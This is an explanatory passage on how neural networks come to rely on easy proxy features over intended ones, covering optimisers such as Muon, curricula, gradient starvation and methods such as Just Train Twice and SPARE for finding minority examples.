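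These tests measured trained networks, so they don't show that Adam learns the intended feature sooner. Adam doesn't remove the other kinds of order either, since the 2019 sine-wave experiments by Rahaman and colleagues and most of the 2024 image experiments by Belrose and colleagues used it or a variant of it. This is probably because Adam rescales the updates to individual weights. In the three-cluster task, separate weights carry the two positions, but in a network that fits sine waves each weight affects many frequencies at once, so rescaling the updates doesn't make the network learn the frequencies at the same speed.

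Muon, which the developers of DeepSeek-V4 used, rescales whole patterns instead of single weights. The gradient for a layer is a matrix that can be split into pairs of input and output patterns, each with its own strength. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 before it updates the weights. In a two-layer linear network, a simplified Muon then makes the two weights a and b of every mode grow at the same constant rate. Both weights start near zero, so their product at time t is t² until it reaches the mode's strength s. The mode is therefore complete at time √s, and weak modes finish before strong ones.

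| Strength of mode | Time to half height, gradient descent | Time to half height, simplified Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 0.71 |

The gradient-descent times assume a starting value of 0.001. The two columns' time units are not comparable, so only the order within each column matters.

To see whether this carries over to nonlinear networks, *To Use or not to Use Muon* trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits. Each image also contained one bright pixel whose position depended on the digit, so the digit and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly. The team then tested the network on images that paired a digit with another class's pixel. With SGD the network followed the digit more often, and with Muon it followed the pixel more often. A linear classifier could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks had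 learned both features but used them to different degrees.

SGD favoured the digit even though a single pixel is the simpler cue, probably because a digit covers many pixels and so has more influence on the gradient. When the team made the extra pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage, and Muon did better. SGD's preference for the stronger feature helps when that feature is the intended one but hurts when it is the proxy, which could explain why Adam did better than SGD with the coloured patch but worse with a faint pixel. The comparison used each optimiser's best score on digits without the extra pixel, which a designer could find only with such test images.

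*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a network that quickly learned a digit's colour, a strong proxy for the digit itself. The digit became dominant only later, and randomness in the data could keep the colour dominant.

Learning everything at once may also make a network generalise worse. In another experiment in the Muon paper, a network received the numbers 1 to 4 from seven sources, each with its own code, and had to produce the same answer through any of seven output channels. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. With SGD, the network also answered correctly on the other 35. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 equally well but did badly on the rest. SGD learns a solution that many combinations share first because it receives more gradient than separate solutions do, and equalising the updates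 removes this advantage.

The evidence for transformers is weaker. The team trained small ones to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. With SGD, the transformer predicted steps of −2, which it had not seen in training, almost as well as steps of 2, but with Muon or Adam it did not. SGD also failed when the team added layer normalisation, when they added the feed-forward layers of a normal transformer, and when they replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the loss that language models usually minimise. Most language models use all three, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Muon has the same drawback in them. The paper also cites separate work in which GPT-2 models trained with Muon memorised more than those trained with Adam or SGD.

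An optimiser's settings can matter as much as the choice of optimiser. When Das and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights, SGD's accuracy with batches of 16 images varied by 22.8 percentage points. Raising the learning rate tenfold reduced this variation to 9.7 points, and also adding a penalty on large weights reduced it to 0.3. Training at the lower learning rate for 5,000 passes instead of 300 made almost no difference. A difference between SGD and Adam may therefore be partly due to poor tuning of SGD.

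### Changing the order of the examples

A curriculum presents training examples in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, tested curricula on 207 people learning to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. The eight bugs differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern, and a rule based on one of these features gave the right answer for six of them.

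Everyone saw each bug equally often over 240 trials. For some people, the exceptions made up a quarter of the trials throughout. For others, they rose from none in the first block to half in the last, or fell from half to none. The researchers also trained a small two-layer network on the exact sequence of trials each person saw.

With a steady mixture, both people and networks tended to learn the rule first. The networks passed 60 per cent accuracy on the rule-following bugs after a median of 48 trials and on the exceptions after 144. Accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance early, as happens when a learner applies the rule to every bug.

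| Order of examples | People who knew rule and exceptions at test (%) | Networks (%) | People who used the rule alone (%) | Networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions increase | 65.3 | 51.4 | 22.2 | 19.4 |
| Steady mixture | 44.4 | 41.3 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Exceptions decrease | 19.4 | 29.2 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

When exceptions came early, people learned in a different order. Half of the first block consisted of exceptions, so the rule was no better than guessing, and only 1.4 per cent of people relied on the rule alone. By the fourth block, when exceptions had become rare, 36.1 per cent did. The rule was equally simple in all three groups, so its simplicity was not enough to make people learn it first.

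Some of the differences at test came from what the network had seen most recently. When Rubruck and colleagues gave every network the same mixed block at the end, the harm from decreasing exceptions disappeared, and the benefit of increasing exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points.

A second experiment, with 1,027 people, combined a curriculum with pretraining. Half of the learners first practised a one-feature rule on a different set of bugs, and the others practised an XOR rule that needs two features. The networks' representations had an effective dimension of about one after the one-feature rule, compared with about three after XOR. Introducing exceptions gradually then raised the networks' accuracy on them by 5.1 points after the one-feature rule and 1.8 points after XOR. This difference disappeared when the researchers froze the hidden layer, so that earlier training could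 change only the output weights.

People showed a similar pattern. After one-feature practice, the gradual order raised the share of people who had mastered both the rule and the exceptions by the last block from 41.7 to 78.8 per cent. After XOR practice, it raised the share from 51.4 to 73.4 per cent. The networks had only three inputs and 32 hidden units, but the experiment isolates an effect that is hard to test in a large model. Earlier training changed how the same curriculum worked, and in the networks it did so through its effect on the representation.

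For language models, reordering the data seems to matter less. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens of the same text in four orders. One was random, and the others sorted passages by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. They trained a model with a billion weights on only the random and verb-variety orders.

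To look for phases of training, Elgaar and Amiri calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint. They fitted a statistical model that assigned every checkpoint of the smallest networks to one of five states. Networks trained with all four data orders passed through the states in the same sequence but spent different amounts of time in each. The states describe the size and structure of the weights, not what the models could do, so two models could pass through the same states while learning different skills.

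The order of the text affected the final models, mainly the small ones. With random order, models of up to 160 million weights deteriorated late in training. This came with a change in the output layer, which the sorted orders largely prevented. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of wh-question by about 9 percentage points on average, and sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. At 410 million weights, the differences in stability and the gain on wh-questions had nearly disappeared.

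Sorting the passages also changed when the models saw each source. The frequency order, for instance, placed much of the computer code early. Code often received low difficulty scores because its words are rare and its structure is repetitive. The models do predict code relatively well, but it is a poor introduction to English. So the results apply to these orders and do not rule out that a better curriculum would help larger models.

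Passage length is another reason why sorting might not change the early stages. Each passage had 2,048 tokens, enough to contain many common words and short phrases, so even sorted text includes unigrams and bigrams from the first step. Rubruck and colleagues could withhold exceptions entirely, but no ordering of ordinary passages can supply longer phrases without also supplying two-word ones.

### Which parts of the order are stable

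The most stable kinds of order seem to have causes that remain when the training recipe changes. Every long phrase contains shorter ones, whatever the order of the training text, which may be why language models of different sizes and architectures all move from single words to longer patterns. The preference for low frequencies persists when Adam replaces plain gradient descent, but large initial weights or rescaled inputs can disrupt it.

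It is much harder to predict which of two separate cues a network will rely on. That depends on how quickly it learns each one, and pretraining, the optimiser and the proportions of the data can change both speeds. Trained on the same images, networks relied on one cue with SGD and the other with Muon. The cue a small network learns first from random weights with SGD is therefore weak evidence about a fine-tuned language model, which starts with different features and usually trains with a different optimiser.

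## How an early proxy can hold back the intended feature

When a proxy and the intended feature predict the same label, the training signal for the intended feature weakens once the network classifies most examples correctly by using the proxy. The proxy's early lead can therefore last a long time, even if the network would have learned the intended feature quickly without the proxy.

### How correct answers weaken the signal

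How strongly an example affects the weights depends on its margin m, which is the label times the network's output. The margin is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. With the logistic loss, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to

q = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

For an untrained network with an output of zero, q is 0.5 for every example. At a margin of 4, q is 0.018, about 28 times smaller. q shrinks whichever feature produced the right answer, so an example that the network already classifies correctly by its proxy contributes little to learning the intended feature.

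*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs whose brightness indicated the class. It did not learn to use the whiskers and body shapes that were also in the photographs. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a simpler example with points in a plane. When horizontal position did not quite separate two classes, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network ignored vertical position.

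Minority examples keep the signal from disappearing. Suppose they make up 10 per cent of the data and the network has learned only the proxy. The loss is then lowest when the output has size log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, which gives q = 0.1 for each majority example and q = 0.9 for each minority example. The average is

0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18

compared with 0.5 before training. Half of the remaining signal comes from the minority examples, although they are only a tenth of the data.

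Qiu and colleagues derived the general formula in 2024. For a minority share λ, the signal for the intended feature falls to 4λ(1 − λ) times its original strength, which is 36 per cent for λ = 0.1 and about 4 per cent for λ = 0.01. They assumed that one part of the network has learned the proxy as well as possible while the rest still outputs almost nothing. Under this formula, the proxy delays learning of the intended feature and blocks it permanently only if λ is zero.

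### A one-input proxy for XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar tracked this process during the training of a two-layer ReLU network on their XOR task, where the third input matches the XOR of the first two in all but a fraction λ of examples.

The proxy has an advantage from the first step. When the weights are small, the output is close to zero, so every example counts equally. The gradient on an input's weight then depends on how that input varies with the label. The linear part of the ReLU function (the s/2 in s/2 + |s|/2) gives the third input's weight a gradient proportional to the average of label times input, which is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 when λ = 0.1. That average is zero for each of the first two inputs, because neither alone carries any information about the label.

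Only the kink in the ReLU function can produce a gradient towards XOR. It does so in examples where the first two inputs determine whether a unit is on or off, because the unit's other inputs nearly cancel. With d inputs and random starting weights, this happens in roughly one in √d examples. The initial gradient towards XOR is therefore about √d times smaller than the proxy's, or 10 times smaller when d = 100.

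The analysis divides training into three phases. In the first, which is very short, each unit's proxy weight takes on the same sign as its outgoing weight, which connects the unit to the output. Some proxy weights start with the opposite sign and have to cross zero.

In the second phase, the proxy weights grow exponentially because, as in a two-layer linear network, larger outgoing weights make the incoming weights grow faster, and vice versa. The XOR weights are not yet suppressed and can also grow exponentially. But the proxy started with a much larger gradient, and by the end of the phase the network's answer matches the third input on nearly every example.

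The third phase takes up most of training. Let γ be the typical size of the margin, positive on majority examples and negative on minority examples. At each step, a proxy weight w₃ changes by approximately

η · w₃ · (1 − λ − ψ(γ)), with ψ(γ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ))

At first ψ is about ½, so the proxy grows at a rate of ½ − λ. As γ increases, ψ approaches 1 and growth slows. Growth would stop at γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), the same output size as in the calculation above. The XOR weights grow much more slowly because their growth rate contains the factor exp(−γ). The minority examples still have a large q, but when λ is very small there are too few of them to compensate.

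The main theorem states that after about log(d)/η training steps, accuracy tends to 1 on majority examples and to 0 on minority examples as the number of inputs d increases. Another researcher had already shown that the same kind of network can learn XOR in about that many steps without a proxy. The proxy therefore delays XOR past the point when the network could otherwise have learned it, but the theorem does not cover later training.

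The theorem also requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d. This condition comes from the third phase, where the proof covers training until γ reaches about log(log d). The proxy keeps growing for that long only if exp(−γ) stays above λ, and exp(−γ) falls to about 1/log d by the end. The limit falls slowly as d grows, from about 0.22 for 100 inputs to 0.07 for a million, but these numbers are not exact thresholds. The theorem also requires a wide network and large batches, though LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same phases in a simulation with 100 inputs, λ = 0.1 and only ten hidden units.

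If λ stays constant as d grows, the proxy weights eventually overshoot the value at which their growth would stop. They then shrink, which weakens the suppression of XOR. In simulations with a large enough λ, several units began to learn XOR at around step 500. The network then classified both majority and minority examples correctly, though it kept the proxy in separate units.

LaBonte and Muthukumar estimated how long the XOR feature takes to overtake the proxy by considering a single unit that contains both. If the proxy has settled at its stable size and the XOR weight starts at 0.001, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ*, where γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ). The time it takes to overtake the proxy follows from this growth.

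| Minority share λ | Signal left for the intended feature, 4λ(1 − λ) | Time for XOR to overtake the proxy (units of 1/η) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 36% | 18 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 84 |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 571 |

The time barely changes between λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.1, although the signal halves, because a more reliable proxy also produces a larger outgoing weight, which speeds up the growth of every weight that feeds into the unit. At smaller λ, this faster growth no longer makes up for the lost signal. The estimate is rough because the two features ended up in different units in the simulations.

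Batch size may also affect which feature the network uses. In the coloured-digit experiments of *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, smaller batches reduced the network's reliance on colour. The paper's theory predicts that full-batch gradient descent favours the proxy and small-batch SGD favours the intended feature. However, the theory assumes that the network already contains a separate group of units for each feature, so it cannot explain how the intended feature first appears.

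### Changing the difficulty of the proxy

The XOR analysis covers only one pair of features. In 2024, Qiu and colleagues varied both the intended feature and the proxy. In one set of tasks, each was a product of several ±1 inputs. In another, each was the sign of a staircase function. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on fresh examples and measured how long it took to learn the intended feature almost perfectly.

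For products, they could calculate the advantage that the proxy has at the start. If the proxy multiplies s inputs and the intended feature multiplies c inputs, out of n in total, the ratio of their initial gradients is roughly

(1 − 2λ) · n^((c − s)/2)

When there are 100 inputs, the proxy is made of two, the intended feature is made of four, and λ = 0.1, the proxy's gradient is about 80 times larger than the intended feature's.

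Simpler proxies generally caused longer delays in the 2024 experiments, but even a proxy almost as complex as the intended feature slowed learning considerably. The proxy's reliability made little difference up to a point, beyond which the delay increased sharply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because a proxy must correlate strongly enough with the label before its gradient exceeds that of the intended feature, and because units that have learned a very reliable proxy are hard to change. A third possible reason is that the formula 4λ(1 − λ) stays fairly close to 1 over a wide range of λ and falls steeply only when minority examples are rare.

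With staircase functions, both features received a useful gradient from the start, and the network learned them together. Its progress on each depended on their relative complexity and on how often they agreed. An easier proxy can therefore slow the learning of the intended feature even when the network has no distinct period of learning only the proxy.

The networks eventually overcame the delay when they had unlimited fresh data, but with a limited dataset, slower learning of the intended feature was associated with worse final performance. The delay can then become permanent, because the network may fit its training examples before it learns the intended feature.

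The team also examined images that combined a digit, 0 or 1, with a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle determined the label, and the digit agreed with it in 90 per cent of examples. Training went much as it had in the artificial tasks. To find out where the network stored each feature, the researchers refitted the final layer twice, once to predict the digit and once to predict the vehicle. Very few hidden units had large weights in both versions, so the two features seemed to occupy mostly separate parts of the network.

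Whether a network later loses its representation of the proxy depends on how often the proxy agrees with the intended feature. When they agreed only about 60 per cent of the time, the representation faded as the network learned the intended feature. When agreement was high, the representation persisted through long training, even with a penalty added to the loss.

### When the proxy is less noisy

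In the XOR task, the network has to combine inputs to find the intended feature, while it can read the proxy directly. But a proxy can also win when both features are equally direct. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, represented each feature as a fixed pattern v added to the input, with some noise of size σ. They compared the features by their noise-to-signal ratio,

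R = σ / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of the pattern. A faint pattern with a lot of noise has a high ratio.

At the very start of training, however, the size of the patterns matters more than the noise. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each proxy pattern appears in 95 per cent of one class and 5 per cent of the other. The intended feature's contribution to the output is proportional to its class's share of the data, 0.5, times the squared length of its pattern, ‖v‖². The proxy's is proportional to the difference between its frequencies in the two classes, 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45, times its own ‖v‖². If the intended pattern has length 1 and the proxy pattern has length 2, the contributions are 0.5 and 1.8. They add up to 2.3 in favour of the right class in majority examples, but in minority examples the proxy points to the wrong class, so the total is 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3.

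The noise becomes important slightly later, once the network has found the best nearly linear rule. Yang and colleagues proved that the intended feature's contribution to the output on majority examples is then at most about √2 · R_proxy / R_intended. If R is 0.1 for the proxy and 1 for the intended feature, this limit is 0.14, while the correct output is 1 or −1. Intuitively, a linear rule with two measurements of the same label gives more weight to the less noisy one. The proxy can therefore get more weight even if the intended feature predicts the label in every example and the proxy does not.

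The proof uses squared error and a two-layer network, and it requires the share of minority examples to shrink as the dataset grows. It covers only the early period in which the network behaves almost like a linear model. The outcome after that depends on whether the network learns the intended feature or merely fits the remaining examples one by one. Yang and colleagues point out that a network can memorise a small minority group, which lowers training error without improving accuracy on new minority examples.

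A 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how memorisation can remove the training signal that remains after a network learns a proxy. One input predicted the label through a simple threshold, with 95 per cent accuracy. Several other inputs each predicted it perfectly, but only through a rule that alternated between the classes across seven intervals. Networks trained on the data reached 98 to 99.9 per cent accuracy on their training examples but only about 95 per cent on new ones, and shuffling the more complex inputs did not change their predictions. They had presumably memorised most of the training examples that the simple input misclassified. When the researchers removed the simple input, the same networks learned the alternating rule and reached 100 per cent accuracy.

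### Not learned, or learned but unused?

A network that follows the proxy on minority examples may not have learned the intended feature, or it may have learned it but given it too little weight in the final layer. If the proxy has a weight of 3 and the intended feature a weight of 1, for example, the network gets every minority example wrong. Changing those two weights would be enough to correct it, because the hidden layers already compute the intended feature.

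Last-layer retraining uses this fact by keeping the hidden layers fixed and refitting only the final layer on balanced data, in which the proxy no longer predicts the label. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) popularised the method, which performed as well as the best alternatives on many standard tests of the time. Its success shows that ordinary training often teaches a network the intended feature when the data contain some minority examples.

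Qiu and colleagues found that refitting the final layer improved their 2024 networks by making the weights on the proxy units much smaller relative to those on the other units. Refitting helped most early in training, which makes sense because the final layer relies most heavily on the proxy when the network has only begun to learn the intended feature. A small balanced dataset was enough for a large improvement. Refitting would also be easy in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, because the units form separate groups. In the setting of their theorem, however, the XOR weights hardly grow, so the refitted layer would probably have little XOR signal to use.

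The digit-and-vehicle task of Shah and colleagues is a harder case, because its training data contain no minority examples. Zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks. The team's 2020 shuffling tests showed that the networks' answers did not depend on the vehicles, but they did not show what the hidden layers contained.

Tsoy and Konstantinov looked at the hidden layers in 2024, using a version with ten kinds of digit and ten kinds of object. They trained an 18-layer network on images in which the digit always matched the object. At intervals, they fitted a new classifier to the network's last-layer features, using images that paired digits and objects at random. The new classifier recognised the object in at most about 45 per cent of images, while the same network trained only on the object photographs reached about 90 per cent. Digits could still be recognised with about 99 per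 cent accuracy.

The 45 per cent accuracy was above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so the features carried some information about the objects. But features learned for digits may be somewhat useful for photographs too, so this result does not show that the network had learned to recognise objects. In one version of the test, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between passes 64 and 256 of training. In another, which let the new classifier use weights of any size, accuracy held up but the weights became much larger. The information about objects had therefore become weaker but had not disappeared.

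*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* revisited the original two-class task in 2026 with a small fully connected network. It tested the network by replacing one half of each image with the same half of an image from the other class. At first, swapping the digits made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the vehicles changed nothing. Training with Muon gave the same result, even though that optimiser strengthens weak patterns in the gradient.

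In a further experiment in the thesis, the network was trained repeatedly from new starting weights. After each round, the three strongest directions in every weight matrix were blocked for all later rounds. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were detectors for the two digits. After many rounds, most of the patterns that identify digits were blocked, and the network began to rely on the vehicles. Swapping the vehicles now produced errors on more than 60 per cent of images. The network could therefore use the vehicles when most of the easier digit patterns were unavailable.

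It is less clear how much the early networks had learned about vehicles. A linear classifier that combined the middle layers of five networks from early rounds distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With five networks from late rounds it reached 69.3 per cent, but the results varied by almost 4 points between runs. The thesis notes that the classifier was large enough to learn some of the distinction itself, and it reports no comparison with untrained networks. The early networks may therefore have learned a little about vehicles, but the evidence doesn't show that they had learned to recognise them but didn't use this in their predictions.

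Even a few disagreements between the two cues seem to change the outcome. In the version of the task in *The Rich and the Simple*, the digit was wrong 5 per cent of the time. Refitting the last layer of an SGD-trained network showed that it had learned a good deal about vehicles without using it. Together these results suggest that a perfect proxy mostly prevents a network from learning the harder feature, while with an imperfect one the network more often learns the feature but underuses it. But the experiments differ in architecture and training, so they do not isolate the effect of the disagreements.

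Blocking the strongest directions is not a general solution either. In the thesis's tests on larger image classifiers, groups of networks trained this way reached 30.4 per cent accuracy on a new kind of data, compared with 29.8 per cent for groups that differed only in their random starting weights.

### Finding minority examples from early mistakes

Last-layer retraining needs balanced data, so someone has to know which examples are in the minority. *Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids labelling the whole training set by treating the examples that a first network gets wrong as the likely minority. The accuracy of this guess depends on how far that network has trained.

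In a training set of 1,000 examples with 100 in the minority, an untrained network gets about 500 wrong, and only about 50 of those are minority examples. A network that follows the proxy exactly gets only the 100 minority examples wrong. A network that has fitted the whole training set makes no mistakes, so the method finds nothing. The first network must therefore stop training between the untrained and fully fitted states. In the XOR task, LaBonte and Muthukumar's first two phases give a minimum training time, because the mistakes may have little to do with the minority until those phases end. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that the method can also fail if the first network overfits its training data.

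Yang and colleagues proposed a different way to find the minority, called SPARE. It groups the examples of each class by the network's output, usually after only one or two passes through the data, and then samples the smaller groups more often. In the earlier calculation, majority examples had an output of 2.3 and minority examples −1.3, so the two groups were easy to separate. The groups' outputs can also differ before the network gets any examples wrong. If the intended feature contributed 1.0 and the proxy 0.8, the outputs would be 1.8 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority. The network would classify both groups correctly, so a method that looks for mistakes would not find the minority.

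Their 2024 comparison used coloured digits, birds against land or water backgrounds, faces with hair colour as the label and gender as the proxy, and cars with both the background and a nearby object as proxies. The table gives each method's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Method | Digits (%) | Birds (%) | Faces (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 62.6 | 47.7 | 28.4 |
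| Just Train Twice | 74.5 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | 83.0 | 91.6 | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Last-layer retraining with known groups | – | 90.4 | 80.1 | 44.5 |
| Ordinary training with known groups balanced | 82.2 | 86.3 | 85.0 | 73.9 |

Both methods that guess which examples are in the minority did much better than ordinary training, so early outputs and mistakes clearly contained useful information on these datasets. But better guesses explain only part of SPARE's lead over Just Train Twice. With its own groups, Just Train Twice reached 83.1 per cent accuracy on the worst group of birds. When the researchers gave SPARE's groups to its second stage, accuracy was 86.2 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the remaining gain came from how SPARE samples examples in the second stage.

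On the car images, which had more than one proxy, Just Train Twice flagged too few minority examples and had to give each one a large weight, which strengthened any other proxy common among them. When it used mistakes from the first pass through the data, a misleading background lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points and a misleading object by 13.3. When it used mistakes from the second pass, the drop from the object shrank to 5.3 points, but the drop from the background grew to 23.3. When both were misleading, accuracy fell by 40.1 points with first-pass mistakes, 52.1 with second-pass mistakes, and 8.9 with SPARE.

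A similar problem arose on a subset of ImageNet in which nobody had planted a proxy. SPARE's groups showed that the network associated green leaves with insects and therefore misclassified many frogs as insects. Just Train Twice raised accuracy on the minority of frogs from 80.8 to 92.3 per cent but lowered it on the minority of insects from 91.7 to 75.0 per cent. SPARE achieved more than 92 per cent on both.

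Both methods did worse in Qiu and colleagues' 2024 tests when the proxy was not much easier than the intended feature. On staircase functions and on a harder set of combined images, giving extra weight to the flagged examples did not improve accuracy in the worst group. Qiu and colleagues argue that the standard datasets make these methods look more dependable than they are, because the proxies in those datasets are much easier than the intended features. SPARE's good results on the same datasets therefore do not show that it works when the two are closer in difficulty.

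It is also difficult to choose when to stop the first network without already knowing which examples are in the minority. For Just Train Twice, researchers try stopping points from the first pass to the sixtieth and normally choose among them using a small validation set in which people have marked the minority examples. SPARE narrows the search to the first few passes, but Yang and colleagues still used marked validation examples to choose among them on the standard datasets. On the ImageNet subset, they instead inspected the groups by eye after 2, 4, 6 and 8 passes, which works only if a person can recognise the proxy.

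## What besides timing decides which feature is used

Methods for finding minority examples among a network's early mistakes rely on the network learning the proxy first. But the feature learned first doesn't always dominate. In a 2024 study by Lampinen and colleagues, ResNets learned colour first but represented shape most strongly. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that networks can also adopt a proxy that is no easier to learn than the intended feature. Which feature a network uses also depends on how prominent each feature is in the input, how much data there is, and how often each pattern occurs.

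### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract and use it).

Each artificial example starts with two numbers, one for the intended feature (c) and one for the proxy (s). Both follow bell curves with a variance of 1, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The value of μ sets the predictivity. With μ = 1.28, the sign of the number matches the label 90 per cent of the time, and with μ = 1.04 it matches 85 per cent of the time. The network receives

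x = α_c · z_c · w_c + α_s · z_s · w_s

where z_c and z_s are the two numbers, and w_c and w_s are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Raising α_s makes the proxy larger in the input but no more informative.

A good classifier should make some use of both features, because two noisy cues can predict better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They scored each by how much more closely its answers followed the proxy than the intended feature on a grid of 900 combinations of the two. Shortcut bias is the network's score minus the best classifier's score, and it lies between −1 and 1.

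In these 2023 experiments, an eight-layer ReLU network relied too much on the more available feature when both features were 90 per cent predictive. Amplifying the proxy enough made the network prefer it even when it was less predictive than the intended feature, with a bias of 0.53 in one case. When the proxy was 64 times larger than the intended feature and 85 per cent predictive, deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks stayed fairly close to the best classifier, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias.

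Learning speed may not be the only cause. Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to calculate what a very wide two-layer network ends up computing. The linear version has no preference for the more available feature. The ReLU version is more sensitive to a more available proxy whenever

α_s · μ_s > α_c · μ_c

so a proxy that is 85 per cent predictive needs to be only about 1.24 times as large as an intended feature that is 90 per cent predictive. In this calculation, the kernel can fit just two patterns, each a mixture of the two features, and both have the same eigenvalue. The network therefore learns them at the same speed, and the preference comes from the shape of the patterns. The calculation predicts the direction of the bias but not its size, and it relies on an approximate kernel and tightly clustered classes.

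The same effect appeared in images. When a coloured circle and a coloured square each predicted the label, a ResNet18 relied too heavily on whichever shape covered more pixels. It relied too heavily on a circle four times as large as the square even when the circle was less predictive. In a test on bird photographs, the bird was always 99 per cent predictive of the label, while the background's predictiveness varied. The network's accuracy depended on the background much more than the best classifier's did. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey made the network rely more on the bird. Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the network's excess reliance on the background, but the pretrained network still responded to these changes. Designers can therefore sometimes reduce a network's reliance on a proxy without collecting any minority examples.

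### Learning as compression

Marty and colleagues treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. Suppose we want to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs. We could send a rule for predicting them, followed by whatever information is needed to correct its predictions. For N examples, the total length in bits is

(length of the rule) + N · (average bits per label)

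A label costs −log₂ p bits if the rule gave it probability p, so confident and correct predictions cost almost nothing.

A network might be trained to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5, with 5 per cent of the training labels wrong. Each digit is red or green, and a rule based on colour alone is right 75 per cent of the time. The images come from two collections, identified by a watermark at the edge of each image. Red digits are labelled high in one collection and low in the other. A network that has memorised the watermarks can therefore combine them with colour to predict every training label, including the wrong ones.

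With the colour rule, encoding a label takes 0.75 · log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 · log₂(1/0.25) ≈ 0.81 bits on average. The digit rule is right 95 per cent of the time, so a label takes 0.29 bits, and with the watermark rule it takes none. Suppose that describing the colour, digit and watermark rules takes 50, 1,000 and 5,000 bits respectively.

| Training examples | Colour (bits) | Digit shape (bits) | Watermark and colour (bits) | Shortest |
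|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 456 | 1,143 | 5,000 | Colour |
| 5,000 | 4,106 | 2,432 | 5,000 | Digit shape |
| 20,000 | 16,276 | 6,728 | 5,000 | Watermark and colour |

The digit rule takes 950 more bits to describe than the colour rule but saves 0.52 bits per example, so it becomes worthwhile at about 1,800 examples. The watermark rule overtakes the digit rule at about 14,000 examples. This third rule is the most accurate on the training distribution, but it fails on images from a new collection.

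If colour matched every label, the digit rule would not shorten the encoding of the labels, so no amount of data would justify its extra length. This agrees with the finding that a perfect proxy can prevent a network from learning a harder feature, although the compression argument does not describe how the weights change during training.

To estimate the length of a rule, Marty and colleagues made every feature except one uninformative and trained networks on more and more examples. They added up how far the loss on new examples exceeded its final value. If the loss were 1 bit for the first 200 examples and 0.1 bits after that, the estimated length would be 200 · 0.9 = 180 bits. By this measure, a simple rule is one that a network learns from few examples, so the account is not independent of ease of learning. However, it uses measurements of each feature alone to predict when a network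 will switch between features, and those predictions could have failed.

The team tested them in 2026 with a small fully connected network on images like those in the example. Without watermarks or wrong labels, the network relied on colour when it had few examples and on digit shape when it had more. In another version, colour alone was useless, 15 per cent of the labels were wrong, and each collection had 50 different watermarks. Reliance on digit shape peaked at an intermediate amount of data, then fell as the network began to use the watermarks, so adding data beyond the peak made the network worse at the intended task.

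Across the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched to digit shape earlier when the colour cue was less reliable, and switched away from digit shape later when there were more watermarks. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because it considers only rules that use separate sets of features, but the networks switched gradually. A real task may have many overlapping cues.

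Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can keep a network from relying on complex, unreliable cues. But to choose the right limit, a designer would have to know about the cue or test on data where it fails. Marty and colleagues also argue that pretraining shortens the description of complex rules, so that a network can adopt them with less data. This should help when the intended feature is complex, but it could also lead the network to adopt a complex proxy from a smaller dataset.

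### When memorising comes first

A network can also fit its training data by memorising individual answers. In grokking, it reaches near-perfect accuracy on the training examples long before it does well on new ones. The standard example is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. According to *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the delay can vary by orders of magnitude depending on the training settings.

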